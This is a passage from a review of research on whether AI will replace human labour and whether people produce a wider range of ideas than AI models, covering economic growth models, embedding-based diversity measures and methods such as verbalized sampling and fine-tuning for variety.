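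For the exploration version of the argument, the AI would also have to match the variety of the whole batch. An AI might match each of ten human stories for $1 apiece but write all ten about lighthouse keepers. If it takes another $500 of attempts to get ten stories as different from each other as the human ones, reproducing the batch costs $510, or $51 a story, rather than the $1 a story estimated by pricing each one separately.

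### Science and the arts

Restrepo counts science as a bottleneck. As long as AI can't do some essential part of science, pay for that part should rise along with the economy. But when Restrepo adds research to the model, he finds that an economy whose knowledge lags behind its research resources should give science priority for compute. The incentive to automate the work of people who come up with new ideas is therefore stronger when growth depends more on those ideas.

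After that, growth no longer depends on the number of scientists. If compute grows at rate *g*, output eventually grows at

*g* × (1 + 1/*β*),

where *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. With compute growing 20% a year and *β* equal to 2, output grows 30% a year, even if the population shrinks. Human scientists still add something, in proportion to the compute they save, but their part of the total approaches zero.

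This result depends on an hour of a person's research being interchangeable with the equivalent compute. According to the exploration argument, the two are not interchangeable, because people look in places where AI does not. The model can accommodate this objection by treating human-style exploration as a separate kind of work that takes its own amount of compute to reproduce. If science needs that work and no amount of compute can reproduce it, people remain necessary. If more compute, or a more varied set of AI systems, can explore the same places, the original result still holds.

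Restrepo lists literature, arts and design as supplementary work, some of which may be left to people indefinitely. This happens when so many people are willing to do the work that their pay is too low to justify spending compute on replacing them. If pay rose to the cost of reproducing the work with compute, AI would start doing it too. A poet might therefore have a secure occupation but earn less than that cost, with little prospect of a raise.

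Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work will not be automated. His formal result is weaker, showing only that some supplementary work may be left to people. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that this could include much of today's work. He also says the boundary between the two kinds of work will depend on what future people want, so his lists are illustrations rather than findings.

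Thompson and colleagues raise an objection that favours artists. Restrepo's equations combine production with people's tastes, and assume that doubling every kind of work doubles the benefit. But as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like entertainment, health care and education. If a richer society wants ever more new stories, storytelling could behave more like a bottleneck. People may also want to do creative work for its own sake, which gives them a reason to keep writing but tends to lower the pay, since they will do it for less.

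### Work that compute cannot replace

Thompson and colleagues also question whether every reproduction cost is finite. Spectators care about an athlete's struggle and achievement, so a machine that performs better does not supply the same thing. When buyers specifically want a person, more compute can't make a machine a substitute, which matters for the human-origin version of the argument. Thompson and colleagues add that growth could still continue if AI can do a set of tasks sufficient for it. A few irreplaceable human occupations would not keep labour's share of income from shrinking unless the economy depended on them.

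Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what happens if an essential task can never be automated. He suggests physical work, because perception and movement take far more computation than people expect. His change to Restrepo's model is to let some tasks require infinite computation. He presents this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks require the same amount, but Restrepo already lets the amount differ between tasks. If an essential physical task can never be automated, labour's share of income settles at that task's weight in production. With equal weights on physical and cognitive work, it stays at one half.

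A very large but finite compute requirement only delays automation. In Bara's example, reproducing physical work takes ten million times as much compute as reproducing cognitive work, and the supply of compute grows about 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, when labour's share falls to zero.

At that growth rate, each tenfold increase in the cost of reproducing novelty delays its automation by about 11.5 years. Bara holds reproduction costs constant, but if they also fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold higher starting cost would delay automation by less than two years. Novelty can protect pay permanently only if it is both essential and impossible to reproduce.

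Scarce compute would protect pay for human novelty for longer. Thompson and colleagues warn that the growth of computing may slow, since yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% between 2015 and 2018. They also cite an estimate that for many visual tasks AI could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stops growing before AI can take over the tasks that are expensive to automate, people keep those tasks and the pay for them.

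### How much direction does AI need?

A separate argument for lasting human work concerns direction and not exploration. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a project as a series of decisions. An AI agent can guess what its user wants for most of them. For the rest, the novel share, the person has to say. People also spend effort checking the results, correcting errors and dividing the project into parts. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, then

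human effort = (novel share + checking + correcting + dividing) × number of decisions.

Doubling a project's size doubles the human effort it requires. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the project's size. In Liang's simulation with a novel share of 30%, an ordinary agent required 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a more capable one required 0.36, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision.

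Liang acknowledges that the assumptions build the proportionality in. They are that decisions are roughly independent, that each is either novel or routine, that checking means inspecting the output, that the goals come from a person, and that the agent doesn't learn during the task. He names three escape routes:

- An agent that keeps learning during a project could need less and less guidance, so that human effort grows only with the logarithm of the project's size.
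- AI could explore and verify its own results. Liang finds this plausible in fields with formal checks, such as mathematics, where AI has since solved major open problems.
- AI could create new ways of thinking that turn much novel work into routine work at once.

He also expects the novel share to shrink as agents gain experience. Total human effort then depends on how fast the number of AI-run projects grows compared with how fast the human effort per project falls. If the number of projects grows tenfold while the effort per project falls by 90%, people work the same hours as before. Anyone using this model to forecast pay would need to measure both trends. Liang's evidence on the size of the novel share is based on tools from early to mid 2025.

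"Novel" also has a special meaning in Liang's model. A decision is novel if the agent can't predict what the user wants, even if the user just has an unusual preference about the layout of a form. A discovery that an AI makes and verifies alone may involve no novel decisions. The model therefore supports the claim that people will be needed to direct AI, which is part of the taste version of the argument, but it doesn't show that people explore more widely.

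### What nobody can measure yet

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead divides work by whether anyone can measure it. Once success at a task can be measured reliably, AI can learn to do it, and its price falls toward the cost of compute, however prestigious the task. Where no such measure exists, wages can rise with the productivity of the whole economy. The wage premium lasts only until someone finds a way to measure the work.

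Good original work is hard to automate partly because it is hard to score. A reliable test of originality and quality would let researchers settle whether people are ahead of AI, but it would also give developers a target for training.

Experts speed up the process themselves when they are paid to judge or correct AI output, because this work produces data that makes their skill cheaper to automate later. The paper calls this the codifier's curse. An expert who refused would gain little, because competitors would supply the data instead. Designers who sell original work that is later used to train AI face much the same problem.

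The paper also replies directly to Restrepo, arguing that the real limit on growth is people's capacity to verify what AI does, and that unchecked AI output can consume resources without producing what anyone wanted. It concludes that people *would* be missed, as verifiers who accept liability for results, as judges between conflicting goals and, for now, as explorers of the unknown.

In Restrepo's terms, though, verification is work that also has a reproduction cost. If AI can do it reliably at a finite cost, his conclusions still follow. The paper's best reason to doubt that AI can is that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks. On this argument, human checkers are valuable because their mistakes differ from AI's, even if they are no more accurate. The argument would be much weaker if developers could build AI checkers whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the systems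 they check.

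## Measuring whether people produce a wider range of ideas than AI

To compare the range of two pools of text, researchers usually use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and then calculate how far apart the vectors in each pool are. Developers train these models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. One widely used model produces 384 numbers per text.

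Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, set out the usual formula. If every vector has length 1, the distance between *u* and *v* is

1 − (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the *cosine similarity*. Identical vectors are at distance 0, and vectors at right angles are at distance 1.

Suppose that three people and three AI models each complete the sentence "Time is…", and that the vectors have only two numbers.

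| Pool | Answers and their vectors | Average distance between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | a river (1, 0); a thief (0.6, 0.8); a candle (0, 1) | 0.53 |
| AI | a river (1, 0); a stream (0.96, 0.28); a tide (0.8, 0.6) | 0.10 |

The distance between the river and the thief is 1 − (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 0.4. The river and the candle are 1 apart, and the thief and the candle are 0.2 apart, so the average distance between the people's ideas is 0.53.

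Another method is to measure how far each text lies from the centre of its pool, which is found by adding up the vectors and scaling the total to length 1. The average distance is 0.20 for the people and 0.03 for the AI models, so both methods rank the pools the same way. Distance to the centre is less reliable for single texts. The thief looks like the most typical answer because it is only 0.003 from the people's centre, but it is that close only because it lies between two very different answers.

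### How the measures can mislead

Nonsense can raise a diversity score. If one AI model had returned random words with the vector (0, −1) instead of the tide, the AI pool's average distance would have risen from 0.10 to 0.77, well above the people's 0.53. A diversity score therefore means little unless someone has also checked the quality of the texts.

Embeddings reflect wording as well as ideas, which can greatly change the size of the result. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared people with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans for a phone and unusual uses for everyday objects. They divided the AI pool's diversity by the human pool's, so a ratio below 1 means the AI pool was less diverse. All nine combinations of model and task were below 1. But Claude's ratio for unusual uses was 0.31 when they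 compared embeddings and 0.72 when they only checked whether two answers named the same use. GPT-5.4's ratio for stories rose from 0.37 to 0.51 when they compared plot summaries instead of the full text.

Gemini reached 0.94 on the same-use measure, but a ratio this close to parity is possible even when the AI repeats itself much more often than people do. If two human answers coincide 2% of the time and two AI answers 8% of the time, the AI repeats itself four times as often. The measure compares how often answers differ, so the ratio is still 0.92 ÷ 0.98, or 0.94.

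A count of distinct ideas favours the larger pool, because an idea that occurs to one writer in 200 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 20 texts and a 99% chance of appearing among 1,000. Pool size hardly affects the average similarity between pairs of texts. In Azad and Baten's tests, this average changed by about 0.1% at most as the AI pool grew from 40 texts to 50. Azad and Baten also drew only one answer per person at a time, so that the participants who gave the most answers didn't dominate the human pool.

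The hardest problem is deciding what to compare. Many studies send one prompt to a model 50 times and compare the results with answers from 50 people. Each person brings different memories to the task, while the model gets the same few words every time. These studies show what happens when many users type similar requests and accept the result, but not how wide a range of ideas AI could produce if someone deliberately varied the prompts. Giving the model different personas narrowed most of the gaps Azad and Baten found between people and AI.

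### Do different models give different answers?

A buyer may get less variety from several AI models than from several people, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

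Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues give a reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they note that it isn't a matched baseline, since answers to different requests have little reason to be alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) set a stricter baseline using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

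Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of 750 answers from 15 recent models and in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. But they point out that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. *Artificial Hivemind* includes no human answers, so it cannot show that the models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

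In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with AI models. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main analysis on seven models from different developers. They measured diversity as the average distance between the responses of two people or two models.

| Test | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
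| Write a chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, averaging 0.711 for originality on the first test against the people's 0.696. Wenger and Kenett found a difference only when they compared the whole pool of model answers with the whole pool of human answers. Part of that gap came from the form of the answers. Counting only one-word uses cut it from 0.28 to 0.14, which is still large. The participants' answers were also broadly as diverse as those of people who had taken the tests before chatbots became common.

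Switching developers seems to add little variety. On a longer list of objects, five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers. Wenger and Kenett later published the study in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) adds human judgments to the evidence from embeddings. It used human readers and three automatic methods to measure how similar pairs of stories were, and found that stories by ten AI models were more alike than human stories written for the same kind of prompt.

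Newer models appear to be converging further. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Patel and colleagues sorted the models into nine periods and measured the distance between models from different providers within each. For unusual uses of objects, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

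The larger of these declines should be treated with some caution. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector, so the distances might shrink if newer models write longer lists or format them more alike. They name response length among the things still to check. Each model also answered each prompt only once.

### Are the extra human ideas any good?

People might produce a wider range of ideas than AI only because they have more bad ones, in which case AI would lose nothing by missing those ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*.

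They first built a measure called EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression), which scores each response on how far it extends a pool beyond the pool's common themes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the responses into sentences, or into separate uses for an object, and turn each piece into a vector.
2. Find the dense clusters of similar pieces, and score each piece on how isolated it is from them.
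3. Sort the pieces again into clusters that can overlap, and subtract each piece's strongest membership from 1. A piece that belongs 0.9 to one cluster scores 0.1, while a piece whose strongest membership is 0.4 scores 0.6.
4. Average both scores over the whole response, repeat with two more embedding models, put the six results on a common scale and average them.

Among uses for a brick, building things and weighing things down are both crowded clusters. Grinding the brick up to make dye is far from both, so it scores highly in step 2. Stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between clusters, so it scores highly in step 3. Step 3 therefore gives high scores to answers like the thief in the earlier example, which would count as typical if scored by distance to the centre.

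Moon and colleagues then compared people with GPT-5-mini on three tasks. One task used essays from people who applied to three US colleges in 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT. Another posed an interpersonal problem about a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. The student depends on the roommate's share of the rent.

| Task | Human responses | AI responses | Human lead on EDGE |
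|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions essays | 1,600 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| Unusual uses for a brick or a knife | 481 lists | 481 lists | 1.30 |
| Advice on the interpersonal problem | 1,018 | 1,018 | 1.14 |

To keep the pools equal, they repeatedly mixed 120 human responses with 120 AI responses and scored them together. The lead is measured in standard deviations, calculated for each of the six scores across the mixed pool. With two equal halves, the largest possible lead is 2, which would occur only if every person had the same high score and every AI response had the same low one. A lead of 1.0 to 1.3 is therefore large.

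The central test scored each human response individually against 120 AI responses to the same task. The score measures how far the response reaches into AI's "semantic blind spots", the regions that AI responses rarely cover. If those regions held mostly bad ideas, the responses that reached furthest into them should have done worse.

| Outcome | Change for a response one standard deviation further into the blind spots, in standard deviations |
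|---|---|
| Essay: creativity | +0.33 |
| Essay: author's SAT score | +0.10 |
| Essay: author's college grades | +0.05 |
| Advice: originality, human raters | +0.20 |
| Advice: originality, automatic score | +0.17 |
| Advice: quality, human raters | +0.02 |
| Advice: effectiveness, automatic score | +0.04 |
| Unusual uses: originality, human raters | +0.03 |
| Unusual uses: originality, automatic score | +0.01 |

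The first five results are clearly positive, and the last four are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Moon and colleagues decided in advance that 0.10 was the smallest decline worth worrying about, and the 95% intervals excluded a decline that large for all nine outcomes. This is good evidence against the objection. It also addresses the concern about nonsense, since careless or garbled answers would have lowered the scores.

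But the test compares people with other people. It shows that unusual human ideas are about as good as more ordinary ones, and both could be worse than AI's. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a pool of AI product ideas was less diverse than a human pool, but an AI idea was seven times as likely as a human one to rank in the top 10% for customers' intention to buy. Moon and colleagues' result is also about averages, while an editor who can print only one story needs to know where the best ideas are.

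The essays also have weaknesses as evidence. They all came from enrolled students, so the colleges had already removed many of the weaker ones. An AI model trained on experts' ratings scored the essays for creativity, though its scores agreed closely with the experts' on essays not used in its training. The task also gave people an advantage in variety because applicants, unlike GPT-5-mini, could write about their own lives.

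GPT-5-mini is a small model from August 2025, and other models might produce ideas that it misses. Moon and colleagues checked this by comparing 240 people's uses for a brick with one list from each of 66 models, using data that Patel and colleagues had collected. The human lead was 1.51, larger than in any of the main comparisons. Human answers in regions that the 66 models rarely covered also received higher originality scores, by 0.17 from human raters and 0.16 from the automatic scorer. So, at least for brick uses, the gap is not limited to one weak model.

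The tasks were also short: the longest was an essay of about 640 words, and the advice was about 54 words long. These results don't show whether the human lead grows or shrinks in longer work, such as a novel or a research project, which involves thousands of connected choices over months.

Moon and colleagues also found that a one-unit rise in EDGE went with a 0.67-unit rise in creativity score among human essays, but only a 0.05-unit rise among AI essays. For AI responses to the unusual uses task, the relationship was slightly negative. An AI text can therefore earn a high creativity score without adding anything new to the pool, so a buyer who wants variety can't find it by picking the highest-rated AI texts.

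### Where AI pools matched human ones

At least one comparison favours AI. An earlier project had asked 73 research teams to use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 of those teams with two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which were each given the task 20 times. Those 20 teams had produced 342 statistical analyses, while Codex produced 359 and Claude Code 1,058.

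Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched human diversity of method and that Claude Code exceeded it. This holds for the number of analyses, but not for how much the analyses differed from one another. For each pair of analyses, the researchers divided the number of choices the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The typical result was about 0.45 for the human teams and for Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. By this measure, Claude Code was as varied as the people, and Codex was much more uniform.

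The task differs from the creativity tests in ways that probably help AI. Analysts mostly choose among established options, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. Trying another combination takes an agent little effort, so it can produce some variety just by trying many. The human teams also shared professional habits. Claude Code's main approach combined the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving in the same analysis, in a way that none of the 342 human analyses did. People varied more on other choices. A quarter of the teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's.

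*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared stories produced over repeated rounds by networks of people, of AI or of both. The AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories, but their diversity declined steadily. The mixed networks started with less diversity, gained the most and finished with the most diverse stories. If the experiment had ended after the first few rounds, AI would have appeared more varied than people.

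People can make a pool of ideas more varied even if their range is no wider than AI's, as long as it is different. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that people and models search in complementary ways, so mixed groups can be more diverse than groups of either kind alone. The immigration study fits this argument. The typical similarity between a human analysis and one by Claude Code was 0.38, lower than the 0.45 within either group, so combining the two groups should produce a more varied pool than either alone. Codex's analyses were more similar to Claude Code's, at 0.55, and adding them instead would have made the pool less varied.

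## Testing whether AI can be made as varied as people

The gaps in the previous section mostly come from AI models with ordinary prompts and default settings. If a better prompt or a little extra training can close them, buyers have no lasting reason to pay people for variety. The useful measurements are therefore how much variety each remedy adds, what it costs and whether it lowers quality.

### Why models repeat themselves

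A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, so it learns that some continuations are far more common than others. Developers call the result a base model. They then train it on example requests and answers (instruction tuning), and usually on human judgments of which answer is better (preference training). When someone uses the model, its sampling settings control how it chooses among possible tokens.

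Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference training narrows a model because raters like familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Within these pairs, the answer that a base model considered more probable tended to have the higher score for helpfulness. Where several answers are equally good, training on such scores makes each new probability proportional to

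(old probability)ᵞ, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

*α* is how strongly raters prefer familiar answers, and *β* is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Any such preference makes *γ* greater than 1, which gives common answers an even larger share.

Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, works in a similar way. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, so a low temperature favours common answers and a high one gives rare answers a better chance. Another setting, top-p, removes the rare options. At 0.9, the model keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest.

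Suppose that a base model completes "Time is…" with one of four images, and that *γ* is 2.

| | A river | A thief | A candle | A sandwich | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 37% |
| After preference training | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% | 53% |
| The same, with top-p at 0.9 | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| The same, at temperature 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 79% |
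| The same, at temperature 2 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 37% |

In the last row, the high temperature exactly cancels the effect of preference training. Real text is harder to fix this way because temperature acts on every token. Raising it makes the candle more likely, but also makes wrong words more likely everywhere else in the sentence.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces diversity most. Zhang and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3, through its training on a poetry task. Its diversity score was 45.4% as a base model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that answers were already very similar after instruction tuning and became only slightly more so in later stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction tuning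 preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage that matters most probably differs between model families.

Fortier and colleagues then showed that much of the narrowness exists before any of this later training. When they gave a base version of Llama 3.1 the start of a metaphor about time, its completions ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. The cheerful opening made the models write like a typical assistant without any retraining.

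The same researchers tried to teach Llama a new image by adding "time is a sandwich" to about a thousand training examples. The model didn't pick up the image and still wrote about rivers 48% of the time. It began using the image only after training with five to seven copies of the sandwich line. Larger amounts of later training data can create a recurring pattern, though. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

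### Simulating 644 writers

Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment is the most direct attempt to replace a varied group of people with AI. In March 2026 they recruited 318 native English speakers and 326 people with 34 other native languages. Each person wrote metaphors for four experiences, including their most boring class and the most disgusting thing they had ever eaten. Every answer had the form "It feels like… This is because…".

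One group wrote without AI. A second group received five complete suggestions from GPT-4o for each metaphor and could use, change or ignore them. The third group had to think of their own metaphors, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain them. Non-native speakers in the two AI groups could work in their own language and have the result translated, and 84 of 228 did.

Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the centre of the other metaphors on the same topic and in the same condition. Lower similarity means a more varied pool.

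| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI refines the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions clearly narrowed the pool. Refinement made little difference to the metaphors but made the explanations more alike. Without AI, non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers. The study detected no difference between the two groups when AI supplied the ideas, but the change in the gap was too uncertain to show that AI had removed the non-native speakers' lead. The pools were most varied where people worked with AI in their own language, though Dong and Yakura treat this comparison as exploratory.

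The extra variety didn't come from weaker work. A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know how the metaphors had been written, rated those by native and non-native speakers about equally when neither group had AI. Metaphors written with AI suggestions got higher ratings on average, but the gains in novelty and surprise were largest among the weakest metaphors. Among non-native speakers' metaphors, only the weakest gained in novelty and surprise.

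Dong and Yakura then tried to simulate all 644 writers with AI. They gave three models a description of each participant, including age, ethnicity, education, income, politics and first language, and asked for metaphors on the same four topics. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the one narrowed by AI suggestions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied simulated pool, with 75.3% of the diversity of the human pool written without AI. Qwen3.5-27B's pool was slightly less varied, and GPT-4o mini's was far more repetitive.

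They next had the simulated non-native speakers write in their native languages and translate the results. This brought Claude's similarity score to 0.528, or roughly 80% of human diversity. People using AI suggestions were still more varied, with a score of 0.457. Raising the temperature made the other two models more varied until their scores levelled off at around 0.50. GPT-4o mini's score fell below that level at a temperature of 2.0, but about one word in seven was gibberish. Claude's developer does not allow temperatures above 1.0.

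Dong and Yakura call the gap a structural constraint that better prompting might not close. Their experiment is too narrow to establish that. They did not ask a model for several different answers at once, train one on human metaphors or combine the three models' answers into one pool. The human participants also had to recall something that had happened to them. The personas had an income and a political orientation but no memories of a boring class, so a fairer simulation would have given each one a personal history.

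The three models are also old. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and developers have since released stronger models than all three. But greater ability may not make models more varied, since Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies became more alike over three years of releases.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest way to get more varied answers from a model is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke will typically give the most typical one, but a model asked for a range of jokes will typically give a range. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below a limit such as 10%, and lowering the limit makes the answers more varied.

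When asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model answering one request at a time kept writing about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, as measured with embeddings. Human judges also rated the output as more diverse, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

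| | One answer per request | Five per request | Five per request, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities adds little on questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers within 50 attempts when asked only to list them, and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities seems to matter more for poems and stories.

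Quality fell somewhat when models wrote several pieces at once, but less in larger models. Asking the larger models to reason first, or to produce their batches over several turns, removed the loss. They also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller models did, which suggests that it will keep working as models improve. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the resulting poems and stories with a pool of human writing, so their results show only that the method makes a model's output more varied than usual. On the Tülu model, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and a base model may itself be less varied than people.

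In the earlier example, matching ten human stories with AI cost $510, of which $500 paid for extra attempts to avoid repetition. If a request for ten different stories gives enough variety on its own, most of that $500 is unnecessary.

Khan and Wester built a tool that steers a model more forcefully away from its usual writing. It first generates 12 answers to find the phrases they share, then penalises those phrases and steers new text away from what a weaker model would write. Semantic diversity rose by between 85% and 167%, depending on the task. The steering produced nonsense unless a further control blocked very unlikely tokens, and steering beyond a certain strength made the text stray from the request without making it more original. The evidence comes from small models and 16 users, and the tool must generate 12 extra answers for each prompt.

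### Training for variety

Developers can also change the model itself, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several ways to do so. One method, DivPO, favours answers that are both good and rare when it selects examples for preference training. Another, CRPO, adds explicit rewards for novelty and surprise to the usual reward for usefulness. These methods address the cause that Zhang and colleagues identified, because rewarding rarity offsets raters' preference for familiar answers.

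Researchers have also tried to make models more varied by adjusting their internal weights. In a test that asks for unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reduced this share by 10.2 percentage points. The same adjustment reduced repetition by only 2.4% in sentences and 5.5% in paragraphs, so a method that works on single words may do little to make stories more varied.

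The strongest evidence that training can match human variety comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four small models started with a matching rate 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Training on too little data could reduce variety, however. One model's matching rate began close to the human rate and rose to more than twice that rate before it recovered.

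They ran a similar test on computer programs, where the two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied. Training moved all four closer to the human level. Some of the Qwen models' initial variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs in the comparison were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model which predicts a population's answers well enough must be about as varied as that population. The difference between the two matching probabilities can be at most

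√*D*,

where *D* measures how much worse the model predicts the human answers than a perfect model would. If *D* is 0.01, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This is a useful guarantee for survey answers, but it soon becomes empty for long texts. An error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a story of 500 tokens, and a limit of √5 on the difference between two probabilities rules nothing out.

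This result seems to conflict with Fortier and colleagues' doubt that later training can fix narrowness. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, because their model also learned the sandwich after enough repetitions. This kind of fine-tuning still leaves people with a role, because the developer needs human answers to train on. It also teaches a model to reproduce variety that people have already shown, which is a smaller achievement than finding ideas nobody has had.

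### Mixing models and searching widely

Users can get some variety by using more than one model or language. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that the model with the most varied answers depends on the request, and describes a system trained to choose among models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having one model think in several languages raises the limit on how varied its answers can become. This fits Dong and Yakura's results, where native languages helped both people and simulated writers.

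Ordinary rewording of the prompt achieves less. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, gave six small models the same word game under 11 prompts, some of which asked for answers nobody else would think of. When he sorted the results by similarity, they fell into six clean groups, one for each model. Switching models therefore changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Wenger and Kenett, however, found little extra variety from switching developers, but they compared models with people. A second model can add more variety than a second prompt and still leave a large gap between models and people.

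Evolutionary search is a more demanding approach. An AI generates many candidates, a scorer rates them, the AI makes new versions of the best ones, and the cycle repeats. If the scorer also rewards difference from earlier candidates, the search can move beyond the kinds of answers the model usually gives, even though each single answer is fairly predictable. The resources it needs depend mostly on the scorer. A computer can run a program thousands of times to measure its speed, but testing thousands of stories requires either many human readers or an automatic judge that favours familiar work, as the raters do.

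Narrow models also make this kind of search less efficient. *PRISM* (2026) explains that such a model keeps trying the same approaches, so it rarely finds a better but less obvious one. Developers therefore have a reason to want variety even if customers don't pay for it. Models now learn mathematics and programming partly by trial and error, and they stop improving when all their attempts are alike. *PRISM* trains a model to produce more varied attempts on demand, which prevented this problem in later training on mathematics and code.

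No direct comparison has yet shown any of these remedies matching a human pool at open-ended creative writing. To test this, researchers could repeat Dong and Yakura's simulation with current models and the remedies combined, then have the same kind of panel rate the results. They should also report the cost per usable metaphor, because human writers could still compete on price with a method that needs 50 attempts for each good one.

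### Competition between AI users

Even an easy remedy matters only if somebody has a reason to apply it. Raghavan's main contribution is a mathematical model of that incentive, in which several producers use AI to make content and each earns less if others make the same thing.

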